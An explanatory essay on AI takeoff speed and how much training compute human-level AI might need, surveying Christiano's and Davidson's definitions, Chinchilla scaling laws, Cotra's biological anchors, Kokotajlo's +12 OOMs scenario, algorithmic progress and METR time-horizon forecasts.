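# How the Scale of Training Needed for Human-Level AI Affects the Speed of AI Takeoff

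## What takeoff speed and training scale mean

AI takeoff is the transition from AI that can do a modest share of human mental work to AI that can do all of it, and then to AI that surpasses people. Takeoff speed is how quickly this transition happens, measured in calendar time. It matters for safety because it roughly determines how long governments, companies and researchers have to respond as the transition happens.

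Takeoff speed may depend partly on the scale of training, meaning the amount of computation and data used to make an AI system. Human-level AI, or AGI (artificial general intelligence), is AI that can do nearly all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. If training it takes only somewhat more computation than training today's largest systems, developers could build it soon after AI first becomes economically important. If it takes millions of times more, they would probably build many intermediate systems first, and the world would have longer to get used to them.

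CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, distinguishes takeoff speed from AI timelines, which concern when advanced AI arrives. For example, advanced AI could arrive in three years after a gradual build-up, or in thirty years all at once. The chapter also treats the speed of progress and its continuity as separate factors.

### Definitions of takeoff speed

The research project AI Impacts notes that the criteria for saying a takeoff has happened are generally ambiguous. The three most common definitions differ in their starting point and in what they measure.

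In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom measures takeoff speed by the time between human-level AI and AI that is radically more intelligent than people. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a set of notes for an online reading group on the book, he calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. These categories seem to be rough, since none covers weeks. Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff likely but did not rule out a slow one.

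The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, defined a slow takeoff by economic growth instead. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. He added a similar condition for an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. At the roughly 3% growth of recent decades, output takes more than twenty years to double, so even a slow takeoff would be an unprecedented economic upheaval. The definition depends on the order of the doublings and doesn't specify how long a takeoff lasts. Christiano expected a slow takeoff because he thought someone would work out how to build a slightly worse version of a powerful AI before anyone built the powerful AI itself, and that the slightly worse version would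 already transform the world.

Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wanted a number of years. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, counts the years between two milestones. At the first, AI could readily automate a fifth of cognitive tasks, and at the second it could readily automate all of them, with each task weighted by its economic value in 2020. Two words in this definition carry precise meanings:

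- "Readily" means that organisations would find it profitable to rearrange their work around the AI, and could do so within a year if they made it a priority.
- "Automate" means more than "perform". The AI has to be capable enough for the task, and there also has to be enough computing hardware to run as many copies as it would take to replace everyone who now does it.

Davidson admits that the 20% threshold is fairly arbitrary, but a few isolated successes, such as self-driving vehicles, could carry AI past 5%, and by 50% the transformation might already be under way. He estimates that automating 20% of tasks would be worth about $10 trillion a year, since about half of the roughly $100 trillion world economy goes to human labour. He considered measuring takeoff by economic growth instead, for example by how many years growth takes to rise from 5% to 30%, but bottlenecks could delay AI's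 effect on output even as it became far more capable. His own measure is harder to observe, because nobody can easily tell what share of tasks AI could automate, and the set of tasks in an economy keeps changing.

The period Davidson measures therefore ends at about the point where Bostrom's begins. Davidson chose the earlier period because he thinks the larger disagreement is about how long it will take to get from AI that is below human level but hugely influential to AI that matches people.

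### How a takeoff can be continuous and still fast

In a continuous takeoff, AI abilities rise through every intermediate level, while in a discontinuous takeoff they jump past some levels. Neither term specifies how long a takeoff lasts, though many writers have used "slow" to mean continuous and "fast" to mean discontinuous.

An example in a reply to the forum post *a slow takeoff might still look fast* shows how much the two ideas differ. In the example, AI is a perfect substitute for people, so world output is human output plus AI output. Human output stays at 100, and AI output triples every year.

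| Years from the point where AI output equals human output | AI output | World output | Growth over the past year |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1 | 101 | |
| −3 | 4 | 104 | 2% |
| −2 | 11 | 111 | 7% |
| −1 | 33 | 133 | 20% |
| 0 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| +1 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

AI's share of world output rises from about 1% to three-quarters in five years, without a jump anywhere in the table. If we take an AI output of 20 as a very rough stand-in for Davidson's starting point, AI goes from there to parity with people in about a year and a half.

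This takeoff is barely slow by Christiano's definition. World output first doubles within a year in the last row. Over the four years before that, it rises from 101 to 200, which is just short of doubling, but ordinary growth in human output makes up the difference. If AI output quadrupled every year instead, the first one-year doubling would begin about six months before parity, and world output would have grown by only about half over the preceding four years. The takeoff would then be fast, even though the curve would be just as smooth. The commenter who gave the example put the chance of a fast takeoff in Christiano's sense at 40–50%, with almost all of that probability on futures close to the boundary between slow and fast.

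The example's realism depends on its assumption of perfect substitution. The same commenter expects people and AI systems to produce more together than the sum of what each would produce alone, as they do today. That would shift some of the growth to earlier years and make the takeoff slower. Another participant thinks this effect is negligible, citing Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that the steps that aren't sped up limit the speed of the whole process. If one slow human limits the speed of the whole chain, firms have good reason to automate it completely.

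"Slow takeoff" misleads in a second way, because it can mean that AI has large effects earlier. For a given arrival date of superhuman AI, gradual progress means that weaker systems are already changing the economy and helping with AI research in the years before it arrives, while those years look fairly ordinary if progress is abrupt. In *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*, the forum writer Raemon weakly expects the gradual path to also take less calendar time on average, since AI would be helping to develop more AI all along. He proposes "smooth" and "sharp", or "soft" and "hard", as replacements.

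The claim that a gradual takeoff brings large effects earlier, however, assumes a fixed arrival date. Someone who expects an abrupt arrival in 2030 and someone who expects a gradual one ending in 2045 may disagree about which path brings large effects sooner. Christiano and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky have argued at length about whether weaker systems would be useful enough to have such effects at all.

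### Training compute and effective compute

The systems at issue are mostly large language models, which are networks with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers train a model on text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next.

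A FLOP is a floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication of the kind that computer chips perform. Training compute is the total number of FLOP that go into training a model. (The similar-looking FLOP/s is a rate, the number of operations that a chip carries out each second.) Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, give a simple way to estimate it. To process one token, the model does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, which makes 2 FLOP. Working out how to adjust the parameters costs about twice as much again, another 4. The total is 6 FLOP per parameter per token:

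training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, so training it took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Numbers this large are easier to compare in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten. A training run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for example, is a thousand times larger than GPT-3's, or three OOMs.

Better algorithms let developers get the same performance from fewer FLOP, which a raw count of operations doesn't capture. Effective compute accounts for this by multiplying training compute by the efficiency of the algorithms, measured relative to some base year. In Davidson's illustration, one FLOP with 2025 software may do as much as ten with 2020 software. He treats the effective compute of the largest training run as the product of the money spent on computation, the number of FLOP per dollar, and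 the quality of the software. If a company spends four times as much, gets twice as many FLOP per dollar, and uses algorithms that are five times as efficient, its training compute rises by a factor of 8 and its effective compute by a factor of 40.

Forecasters can express the difficulty of human-level AI as a training requirement, which is the amount of training compute that would suffice with the algorithms of a stated year. The distance between Davidson's 20% and 100% marks, which he calls the effective FLOP gap, can be measured on the same scale. Davidson acknowledges that his framework is limited by its assumption that some amount of compute would have been enough even with the ideas of 2020, and that later algorithms only lower that amount. He also leaves out training data and training environments as separate inputs. A wholly new approach to AI would fit poorly into this framework.

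### What a scaling law predicts

Language models improve in a regular way as training compute increases. Kaplan and colleagues trained models ranging from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters and measured their loss. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, and it is lower when the model gives more probability to the tokens that actually come next. They found that loss falls as a power law, which means that multiplying compute by a given factor always multiplies the loss by the same fraction. Such a formula is called a scaling law.

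The exponent in their fit for compute is about 0.05, so ten times as much compute, well used, lowers the loss by about 11%, and a thousand times as much lowers it by about 29%. For example, a model with a loss of 2 nats gives the correct next token a geometric mean probability of about 14%. After a thousandfold increase in compute, that probability would be about 24%.

Some scaling trends span more than seven orders of magnitude, but nobody has derived them from first principles as laws that must hold. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, describes scaling laws as local empirical models, since different experimental settings can give different slopes. Loss also has a minimum above zero because text is partly unpredictable even to a perfect reader, and later formulas include this minimum.

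The more serious limitation for takeoff is that loss is an average over all kinds of text, and a scaling law doesn't predict which abilities appear as loss falls. A 1% improvement could come from slightly better guesses about common phrases, or from a new ability to follow a long proof, which affects very few tokens. Developers usually learn which abilities a model has by testing it after training. Davidson's framework has part of the same problem. Given his assumptions about how automation depends on effective compute, it can be used to forecast when AI could readily automate 30% of research and development, but not when AI would become superhuman at persuasion or gain situational awareness (knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances), which may matter more for safety than any average.

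So a forecast of takeoff from compute has to link compute to loss, and loss to the ability to do people's work. Researchers have measured the first link a good deal and the second much less, and most of the disagreement about training requirements is about the second link.

### How to divide compute between parameters and data

Training compute is about 6 × parameters × tokens, so a developer with a fixed amount of compute who doubles a model's parameters must halve the number of training tokens. Kaplan and colleagues advised using most of any increase in compute to make the model larger. For ten times the compute, they recommended a model 5.5 times larger, trained on 1.8 times as many tokens.

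Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and came to a different answer. One of their three methods was to fit the loss L to a formula in the number of parameters N and the number of tokens D:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here E is the lowest possible loss, the second term is the loss added by having too few parameters, and the third is the loss added by training on too little data. A compute budget is split best when shifting a little compute between parameters and data no longer lowers the loss. That happens when αA/N^α equals βB/D^β. If the two exponents are the same, the condition simplifies to D/N = (B/A)^(1/α). Compute does not appear in it, so the best number of tokens per parameter is the same at every budget. The best parameter and token counts therefore both grow in proportion to the square root of compute.

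The measured exponents are close to equal. In the three methods, parameters grow as compute to the power 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, and the exponents for parameters and tokens add up to 1. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that the formula needs an α of about 0.35 and a B about 2.85 times as large as A to give the usual rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter.

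Hoffmann and colleagues attributed their disagreement with Kaplan's group partly to the earlier experiments' use of one fixed schedule for the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters), regardless of how long training lasted. This made short runs look worse than necessary. The earlier models were also mostly much smaller. Hoffmann's group tested the new rule by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla used the same compute as an existing model, Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, and it outperformed Gopher across a large range of tests. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, Chinchilla averaged 67.5%, more than 7 points above Gopher.

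*Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, reports that other groups have also found near-equal scaling, though at least one of them found that fewer tokens per parameter are best when the data are of higher quality. Developers do not always follow the rule. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that some deliberately train a small model on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, because a small model is cheaper to run afterwards. This affects takeoff too, since the compute needed to run a model determines how many copies a given stock of chips can support.

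The two rules split a large increase in compute very differently between parameters and text. For a thousandfold increase, the exponents of Kaplan and colleagues imply about 155 times as many parameters but only 6 or 7 times as much text. Under equal scaling, both rise about 32-fold, so a model trained with a thousand times Chinchilla's compute would have about 2.2 trillion parameters and need about 44 trillion tokens of text.

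### If human-level AI is a small step away

If the training requirement is low, perhaps a few orders of magnitude above today's largest runs, Davidson's argument implies a faster takeoff, because less effective compute separates the first economically important systems from human-level ones and developers can cover that distance more quickly. The forum essay *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, which lays out a case associated with OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, includes the claim that a slow and continuous takeoff is more likely if advanced AI comes soon than if it comes late. The two positions are not strictly contradictory, since a low requirement and an early date are different things, but they lead to opposite expectations about whether human-level AI would arrive suddenly if it were only a small step from today's training runs.

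## How forecasters estimate the training compute that human-level AI needs

Nobody has trained a human-level AI, so forecasters have to estimate its training requirement indirectly. The best-known attempt, Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), compares AI with the human brain. Her framework, usually called Bio Anchors, estimates how much compute researchers would have needed to train transformative AI (TAI) with the algorithms of 2020, given a few years to work out how to use that much compute. TAI is AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, which Cotra takes to mean a roughly tenfold rise in the rate of economic growth, from about 3% a year to 30%.

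The brain shows that some amount of computation is enough to produce general intelligence. But as Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains, it isn't obvious how much computation went into "training" the brain. One could count the computation in a single person's childhood, or in the whole of evolution. Cotra works out six answers, which she calls anchors, and gives each a probability.

### The size of a brain-like model

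Three of the six anchors start from the computing power of an adult brain. The brain has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses (connections between neurons), and each passes on a signal roughly 0.1 to 2 times a second. Cotra's central estimate is that this amounts to about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. She multiplies this by ten because she expects the AI designs of 2020 to be somewhat less efficient than evolved ones. Her model therefore uses about 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second (one second's worth of thinking at human speed).

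Cotra next estimates the number of parameters. An ordinary neural network does between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter each time it runs, and she expects a model working at human speed to run between 0.1 and 10 times a second. For comparison, people speak about 2.5 words a second, and the fastest video game players react in about a tenth of a second. Multiplying the two ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second. Cotra settles on about 30, which implies 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, or about 1,700 times as many as GPT-3.

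The training requirement is then a product of three numbers:

training compute = FLOP per subjective second × horizon length × number of data points

Cotra estimates the number of data points from the number of parameters, using scaling laws like those of Kaplan and colleagues. Her median is about 22 trillion data points, according to a comment on her later *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*. With a horizon length of 32 seconds, training would take 10¹⁶ FLOP per second × 32 seconds × 2.2 × 10¹³ data points, or about 7 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

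### Horizon length

Horizon length is the amount of experience that goes into one data point. It is roughly how long someone would have to watch a model work to tell whether it was doing better than a slightly different version. The horizon is about a second for predicting the next word, a few minutes at most for handling customer service calls, and could be months or years for learning a new profession.

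Cotra calls the horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty, and she uses three anchors with median horizons of about half a minute, nine hours and one year. The median compute requirement rises from 10³¹ FLOP for the shortest horizon to 10³⁸ FLOP for the longest, so the differences among these anchors come mostly from assumptions about how models learn and much less from the size of the brain.

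Cotra's argument for a long horizon starts from how much experience neural networks need to learn. GPT-3 trained on text that would take a person about 3,000 years to read, and AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for playing the video game StarCraft, trained on 400,000 years of play. An AI scientist would have to learn new subjects from a small amount of experience, and Cotra thinks developers would probably have to train this ability directly. Evolution selected for it over generations that lasted months or years, so by default she expects the horizon to be about as long as one of those generations.

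She estimates the cost of a smaller case, training a model to learn an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person does. She assumes a horizon of one hour and a model with 3 billion parameters, between a bee's brain and a mouse's in size. Training it would take about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and cost about $200 million at her assumed prices. She offers this cost as a reason nobody had done it by 2020.

Developers could also shorten the horizon in several ways. They can reward actions that they expect to bring later benefits, much as parents reward children for doing homework. A model can learn short steps of reasoning and chain them into long ones. Some skills also transfer on their own from short tasks to long ones. Small differences in how well they transfer can greatly change the training requirement, as another of Cotra's examples shows. Suppose that training covers tasks of one second, ten seconds,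 a hundred seconds and so on, up to about 32 years. If 80% of the data covers the shortest tasks, 80% of the remainder covers the next shortest, and so on, the average horizon is about 15 minutes. If the share is 20% each time, the average is 4.4 years, and the training requirement is about 150,000 times higher.

### Childhood, the genome and evolution

The lifetime anchor is the amount of computation one person's brain does from birth to about age 32. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for a billion seconds, this is 10²⁴ FLOP, only a few times more than GPT-3's training run. Cotra multiplies it by a thousand, partly because AI systems need much more data than people and partly because babies may inherit useful expectations about faces, objects and language. She still finds this anchor implausible. She argues that if so little compute were enough, some well-funded company would already have built transformative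 AI, or at least something that made far more money than the AI of 2020 did.

The genome anchor starts from evolution's search over genomes, which are much smaller than brains. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes of information, so Cotra imagines training, with a horizon of years, a model that has about 750 million adjustable parameters but computes as much as a brain. Each parameter would have to take part in millions of operations per second, and nobody knew how to design such a network. She finds the anchor more useful as a guess about how much of an ordinary network's training would need a long horizon.

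The evolution anchor is the total computation done by the nervous systems of all our ancestors and their contemporaries. Neurons appeared roughly 10¹⁶ seconds ago. Cotra assumes the typical ancestor was about as simple as a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system does perhaps 10,000 FLOP per second. She also assumes that about 10²¹ such animals were alive at any time. Multiplying the three numbers gives 10⁴¹ FLOP.

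Researchers could probably be more efficient than evolution, since they wouldn't need such large populations and could select for intelligence directly. By this count, AlphaStar's training used less computation than a single second of evolution. But the count leaves out the computation needed to simulate an environment rich enough to favor intelligence, which repeating evolution would also require and which could be large.

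### The weights and the resulting distribution

| Anchor | What the estimate is based on | Median requirement (FLOP, 2020 algorithms) | Cotra's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in one brain up to age 32, times about 1,000 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, about half a minute per data point | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | Genome-sized parameter count, years per data point | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
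| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, about nine hours per data point | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, about a year per data point | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | Computation in all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than evolution | | 10% |

The lifetime figure in the table is ten times the one calculated above because Cotra adjusts for the fact that transformative AI did not exist in 2020. She rules out any requirement below 10²³ FLOP, the size of AlphaStar's training run, which cost only about $1 million. She also lowers the probability of requirements between 10²³ and 10²⁷ FLOP. Together, these adjustments remove about 30% of the lifetime anchor's distribution and 10% of the short-horizon anchor's, and hardly affect the other anchors.

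Combining the anchors with these weights gives a distribution with a median of roughly 10³⁵ FLOP. The probabilities are Cotra's own judgements, and she says other people's could reasonably differ. For example, she thinks someone could defend a 25% chance that even the evolution anchor is too low, but not a 50% chance.

She estimated when a developer could afford the required compute, given falling hardware prices, rising budgets and better algorithms. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, a blogger's account of the debate, gives her results as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

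In her 2022 update, Cotra brought her median forecast forward to about 2040, with a 35% chance by 2036. An argument in the comments on the update gives one reason to raise the estimated training requirement and one to lower it. Cotra had assumed that the data a model needs grows as the number of parameters to the power 0.8, but Hoffmann and colleagues had since found that the two should grow in proportion, which raises the data requirement for a model the size of a brain. However, a human lifetime supplies limited data, so evolution may have given us large brains to make the most of it. If so, an AI system with plenty of data could match human performance using a network much smaller than the brain.

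### Kokotajlo's thought experiment

Instead of asking what a particular design would cost, one can fix the amount of compute and ask what people could build with it. Kokotajlo (2021), in *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, imagines that every computer became a trillion times faster in 2016, with memory and bandwidth to match. By 2020, projects that really used 10²³ FLOP would have used 10³⁵. Would any of them have produced transformative AI by the end of that year? Daniel Kokotajlo, a philosopher who works on AI forecasting, describes five projects that he thinks might have. Three of them show the range:

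- OmegaStar is AlphaStar made ten million times larger, to about the size of a human brain. Developers train it on all 30,000 or so games in the Steam online store, giving it as much practice at each as AlphaStar had at StarCraft. It also learns to predict text, images and video, and billions of people talk to it.
- Amp(GPT-7) is a language model with 10¹⁷ parameters, trained on 10¹⁷ pieces of text, audio and video. Its developers build a large library of instructions for it, such as ways to split a vague question into precise ones. They then assemble many copies into a kind of bureaucracy, in which some copies divide up a task, others do the parts, and others combine the results. They run thousands of different bureaucracies, keep the best, and repeat.
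- Crystal Nights is a rerun of evolution in a virtual world. Cotra's evolution anchor is a million times over the budget, so the developers have to be a million times more efficient than nature. They start with large-brained land animals, make big brains cheap to maintain, and reward creatures directly for solving puzzles.

Training GPT-7 would take 6 × 10³⁴ FLOP by the usual rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per data point. That fits the budget, but leaves less room than Kokotajlo's rounded figure of 10³⁴ does.

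Kokotajlo gives a 90% chance that something in this world would be transformative. He would say 99% if he didn't allow for other people's disagreement and for obstacles he hasn't thought of. The question is equivalent to whether the training requirement is 10³⁵ FLOP or less, so Cotra's distribution implies a chance of about 50%. Kokotajlo estimates that anyone who says 80% should expect transformative AI around 2040, about ten years earlier than Cotra did.

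The thought experiment makes it easier to notice routes to transformative AI that need less compute. An anchor estimates the compute needed for one route, and someone with that much compute might find a better use for it. But the argument depends heavily on Kokotajlo's inability to picture how all five projects could fail, and people are often bad at picturing obstacles in technologies that nobody has built. The scenario is also optimistic about data, because developers get a trillion times more compute but have to find 10¹⁷ useful data points themselves.

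### Davidson's estimate and Kokotajlo's

Davidson used Cotra's distribution in his model of takeoff. His best guess is 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, ten times her median, because AI that can do all cognitive work is harder to build than AI that transforms the economy. His model still gives a median date of 2043 for AGI, ten years earlier than Bio Anchors, because he expects developers to spend more on the largest training run and includes AI's contribution to AI research.

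Kokotajlo, commenting on Davidson's work, proposed 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP instead, the median he had in mind in 2021. This is about three million times lower than Davidson's figure.

On Cotra's scale, 3 × 10²⁹ falls between the lifetime and short-horizon anchors. A requirement that low makes sense if a model can be much smaller than a brain, or if it learns far more from each data point than the scaling laws of 2020 implied. If the requirement is 10³⁶, the model would be closer to brain size and would need to learn from long stretches of experience. Both numbers are estimates, and in 2020 there was little evidence for choosing between them.

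### Whether biology constrains the answer

Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, argues mainly that biological estimates are of very little use for predicting when AGI will arrive. The essay is an imaginary dialogue that begins with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who projected in 1988 that strong AI would arrive around 2010. In Yudkowsky's view, nobody can work out how much computation AGI needs until they know how to build it, and people have rarely predicted a new technology by comparing some low-level measure with its biological counterpart. He also expected that a new paradigm would arrive before the old one became affordable, and that its effect wouldn't look like a steady improvement in efficiency.

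Defenders of Bio Anchors reply that it was meant to give a soft upper bound on the requirement, not a precise estimate. They argue that if nobody finds a better method, scaling up known ones should work with around this much compute, and that a new paradigm would only bring the date forward. Yudkowsky agrees about the direction of the error, since he thinks Cotra's dates are too late, but he doesn't think the bound is informative. Knowing that the requirement is probably below 10³⁵ doesn't help much with planning for the next decade if it could be anywhere below that.

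I think the defenders are right that an upper bound is useful, and this one was evidence against the view that transformative AI was centuries away. But the bound isn't firm, since Cotra herself gave a 10% probability to "none of these".

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, compares Cotra's and Yudkowsky's positions with what has happened since. Progress has mostly come from larger data centres and better versions of known methods, much as Cotra's framework implies, and the paradigm shift that Yudkowsky expected hasn't happened. His dates still look better than hers. He had argued that AI would come sooner than the 2050s, either because current methods would pay off quickly or because someone would find new ones, and the first seems to be happening. The choice of anchors mattered less than the critics thought, since the model's dates barely change if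 one keeps only a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days. Nobody can check the training requirement itself until someone builds human-level AI.

### How fast better algorithms lower the requirement

Cotra's largest known error concerned how fast algorithms improve, the part of the model she said she had spent the least time on. Her main source was a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who retrained image-recognition models from different years until each matched AlexNet, a model from 2012. By 2019, the best model needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet had, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed that the compute needed for transformative AI would fall more slowly, by a factor of about 1.3 a year, because researchers can't directly optimise for a task that no system can do yet.

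Astral Codex Ten reports that Epoch AI later estimated algorithmic progress at 3x a year. The blog attributes the higher estimate to AlexNet's task having become easy by 2020, since measured progress can be ten times faster on hard tasks, where there is more left to improve. Over six years, algorithms become about 5 times more efficient at 1.3x a year and 729 times more efficient at 3x. When the analyst John Crox put Epoch's numbers into Davidson's model, the estimated date for AGI moved to 2030.

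We convert a compute requirement stated for 2020 algorithms into one for 2026 algorithms by dividing it by the factor by which algorithmic efficiency improved over those six years. Estimates of the yearly rate vary, so the table also includes a faster rate of 6x per year.

| Requirement with 2020 algorithms | In 2026 at 1.3x a year | In 2026 at 3x a year | In 2026 at 6x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
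| 10³⁶ FLOP (Davidson) | 2 × 10³⁵ | 1.4 × 10³³ | 2 × 10³¹ |
| 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP (Kokotajlo) | 6 × 10²⁸ | 4 × 10²⁶ | 6 × 10²⁴ |

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took on the order of 10²⁵ FLOP to train. If algorithms improve 3x a year, Davidson's figure is still about a hundred million times larger than that, while Kokotajlo's is only a few dozen times larger. The last cell of the table is hard to believe, because it would mean that developers in 2026 could train human-level AI with less compute than GPT-4 took. They have been using much more compute than that on systems that still fall short of human level. So if the requirement really was 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2020, the algorithmic progress that matters for human-level AI has probably been slower than 6x a year.

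### Whether efficiency gains depend on scale

The conversion assumes that a better algorithm saves the same fraction of compute in a small training run as in a huge one. If the fraction changes with scale, no single number describes an algorithm's efficiency, and effective compute isn't well defined.

The factor by which a better algorithm reduces the compute needed can depend on the scale of training. Suppose that loss falls as compute to the power −0.05 with an old algorithm and −0.06 with a new one, ignoring the minimum loss that no model can get below. The compute that the old algorithm needs to match the new one then grows as the new one's compute to the power 0.06/0.05, or 1.2. The saving, which is the ratio of the two amounts of compute, therefore grows as the new algorithm's compute to the power 0.2, and becomes about four times larger with every thousandfold increase in scale. Someone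 who measured the saving at 10²⁵ FLOP and applied it to a run of 10³³ FLOP would underestimate it by a factor of about 40.

This makes the conversion uncertain. A very large requirement would fall by more than the table shows if gains grow with scale, and by less if they shrink. For example, switching from Kaplan's rule for dividing compute to Hoffmann's should save more in larger runs, because the two rules diverge as compute grows.

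### Why forecasters moved to time horizons

By 2025, many forecasters had switched from brain-based estimates to time horizons, which measure the length of tasks, in the time they take skilled humans, that a model completes at a stated success rate. Most of the measurements come from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) makes a typical calculation, which doesn't include a FLOP figure. If time horizons double every 170 days, models will complete month-long tasks 80% of the time in about four years, and AI research might then start to speed up substantially.

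An advantage of this method is that every new model provides evidence, whereas nobody can observe the training requirement before someone meets it. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved one of his medians from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because of new METR measurements. That median is for when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Time horizons also measure what models can do, so forecasters don't have to guess how a lower loss turns into useful work.

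Fast growth in effective compute has also made the old disagreement about training requirements less important for forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive. At 10.7x a year, the rate that Astral Codex Ten takes from Epoch, developers would cover the 6.5 orders of magnitude between Davidson's requirement and Kokotajlo's in a little over six years, if growth could continue at that pace. At the 3.6x a year that Cotra and Davidson had expected, they would need almost twelve.

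These forecasts still use compute. AI Futures Project estimates the effective compute that its coding milestone requires from time horizons, which measure AI abilities, whereas Bio Anchors based its compute estimates on biology.

METR's time horizon measures how long a task a finished model can do, while Cotra's horizon length measures how much experience goes into each data point during training. A model could learn mainly from short data points and still manage long tasks, and Cotra listed this kind of carry-over as one reason the training horizon might be short. METR's results therefore don't necessarily rule out her shortest anchor, although Astral Codex Ten treats them as doing so because models can already do tasks that take people seconds and are still not AGI.

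Cotra now works at METR and makes forecasts from time horizons herself. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), on her blog Planned Obsolescence, she reports that her January 2026 predictions already looked much too conservative by March. She adds that METR has few tasks long enough to challenge the newest models, which makes its estimates for them very uncertain, and that long projects often break down into shorter ones. If most month-long software projects are a series of week-long tasks, an AI system that can reliably do the week-long tasks might suddenly be able to do projects of almost any length, and the trend in time horizons would no longer be a good basis for forecasts.

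Forecasters who extrapolate a trend also assume that whatever drives it will continue. Redwood Research is not very confident about extending the doublings for four years, partly because growth in compute will probably slow towards the end of that period. Forecasters who use time horizons therefore still need to estimate how much further developers can scale up and how much the extra compute would improve AI's abilities.

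## Whether a thousand times the current scale would be enough

The answer depends on what counts as the current scale. In 2020 the largest language model was GPT-3, which took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train, so a thousand times more was 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At least one developer has since passed that mark. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4, released in 2025, which is the largest published estimate for any training run. We can therefore compare the 2020 forecasts with what happened, and then ask whether a thousand times Grok 4's training compute, or 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP, would be enough.

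The answer also depends on whether "scale" means parameters or compute. In 2020, people often meant parameters. A model with a thousand times as many parameters needs a thousand times the compute if its developers train it on the same amount of text, but a million times the compute if they increase the text in proportion, as Hoffmann and colleagues recommend.

### What forecasters expected in 2020

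In August 2020, a few months after GPT-3 appeared, 14 people posted forecasts for human-level AI on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write. Each spread their probability over the years up to 2100, with the rest on later dates or never. The average forecast, weighted by readers' votes, had a median of June 2047, with about a 30% chance by 2036 and about 20% on dates after 2100. This is only a rough guide to opinion, because the participants used different definitions. One forecast a system that can see, talk, act and reason, while another required an AI better than any living person at every task.

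Several participants first asked whether existing methods would be enough, and then gave each answer its own range of dates. Ethan Perez, a machine learning researcher, gave existing methods a 25% chance, which he calculated from three steps:

- A language model reaches human-level language ability (probability 3/4, about 2.5 years).
- Developers give it vision as well (2/3, another 4 years).
- They teach it to act, for example to navigate web pages or trade stocks (1/2, another 2 years).

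Each probability assumes the earlier steps have succeeded, so the chance of all three is 3/4 × 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/4. The times add up to 8.5 years, which fits his median of 2029 for this route. He gave the other 75% to futures in which AI needs fundamental breakthroughs. Since he found such breakthroughs hard to predict, he spread that probability evenly over the rest of the century and assigned some to later years.

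For the first step, Perez counted on models with a thousand times GPT-3's parameters and design tricks worth another factor of 100. He thought chips would struggle to exchange data fast enough beyond a thousandfold. Another participant agreed that bandwidth was the difficulty, but replied that people hugely underestimated how much room there was to scale up. An Nvidia A100 chip reads its 40 GB of memory at 1.6 TB a second. For only $40,000, one could buy 350 TB of solid-state storage, but its total bandwidth would be about the same. They thought engineers could get around this with denser memory, stacked chips and optical links, and that a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project might reach ten million times GPT-3's size within 15 years. The speed of light wouldn't prevent this either. A signal takes about 5 milliseconds to hop between neurons, and light travels 1,500 km in that time,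 so even a computer the size of the Moon could pass signals between its parts about as fast as a brain does.

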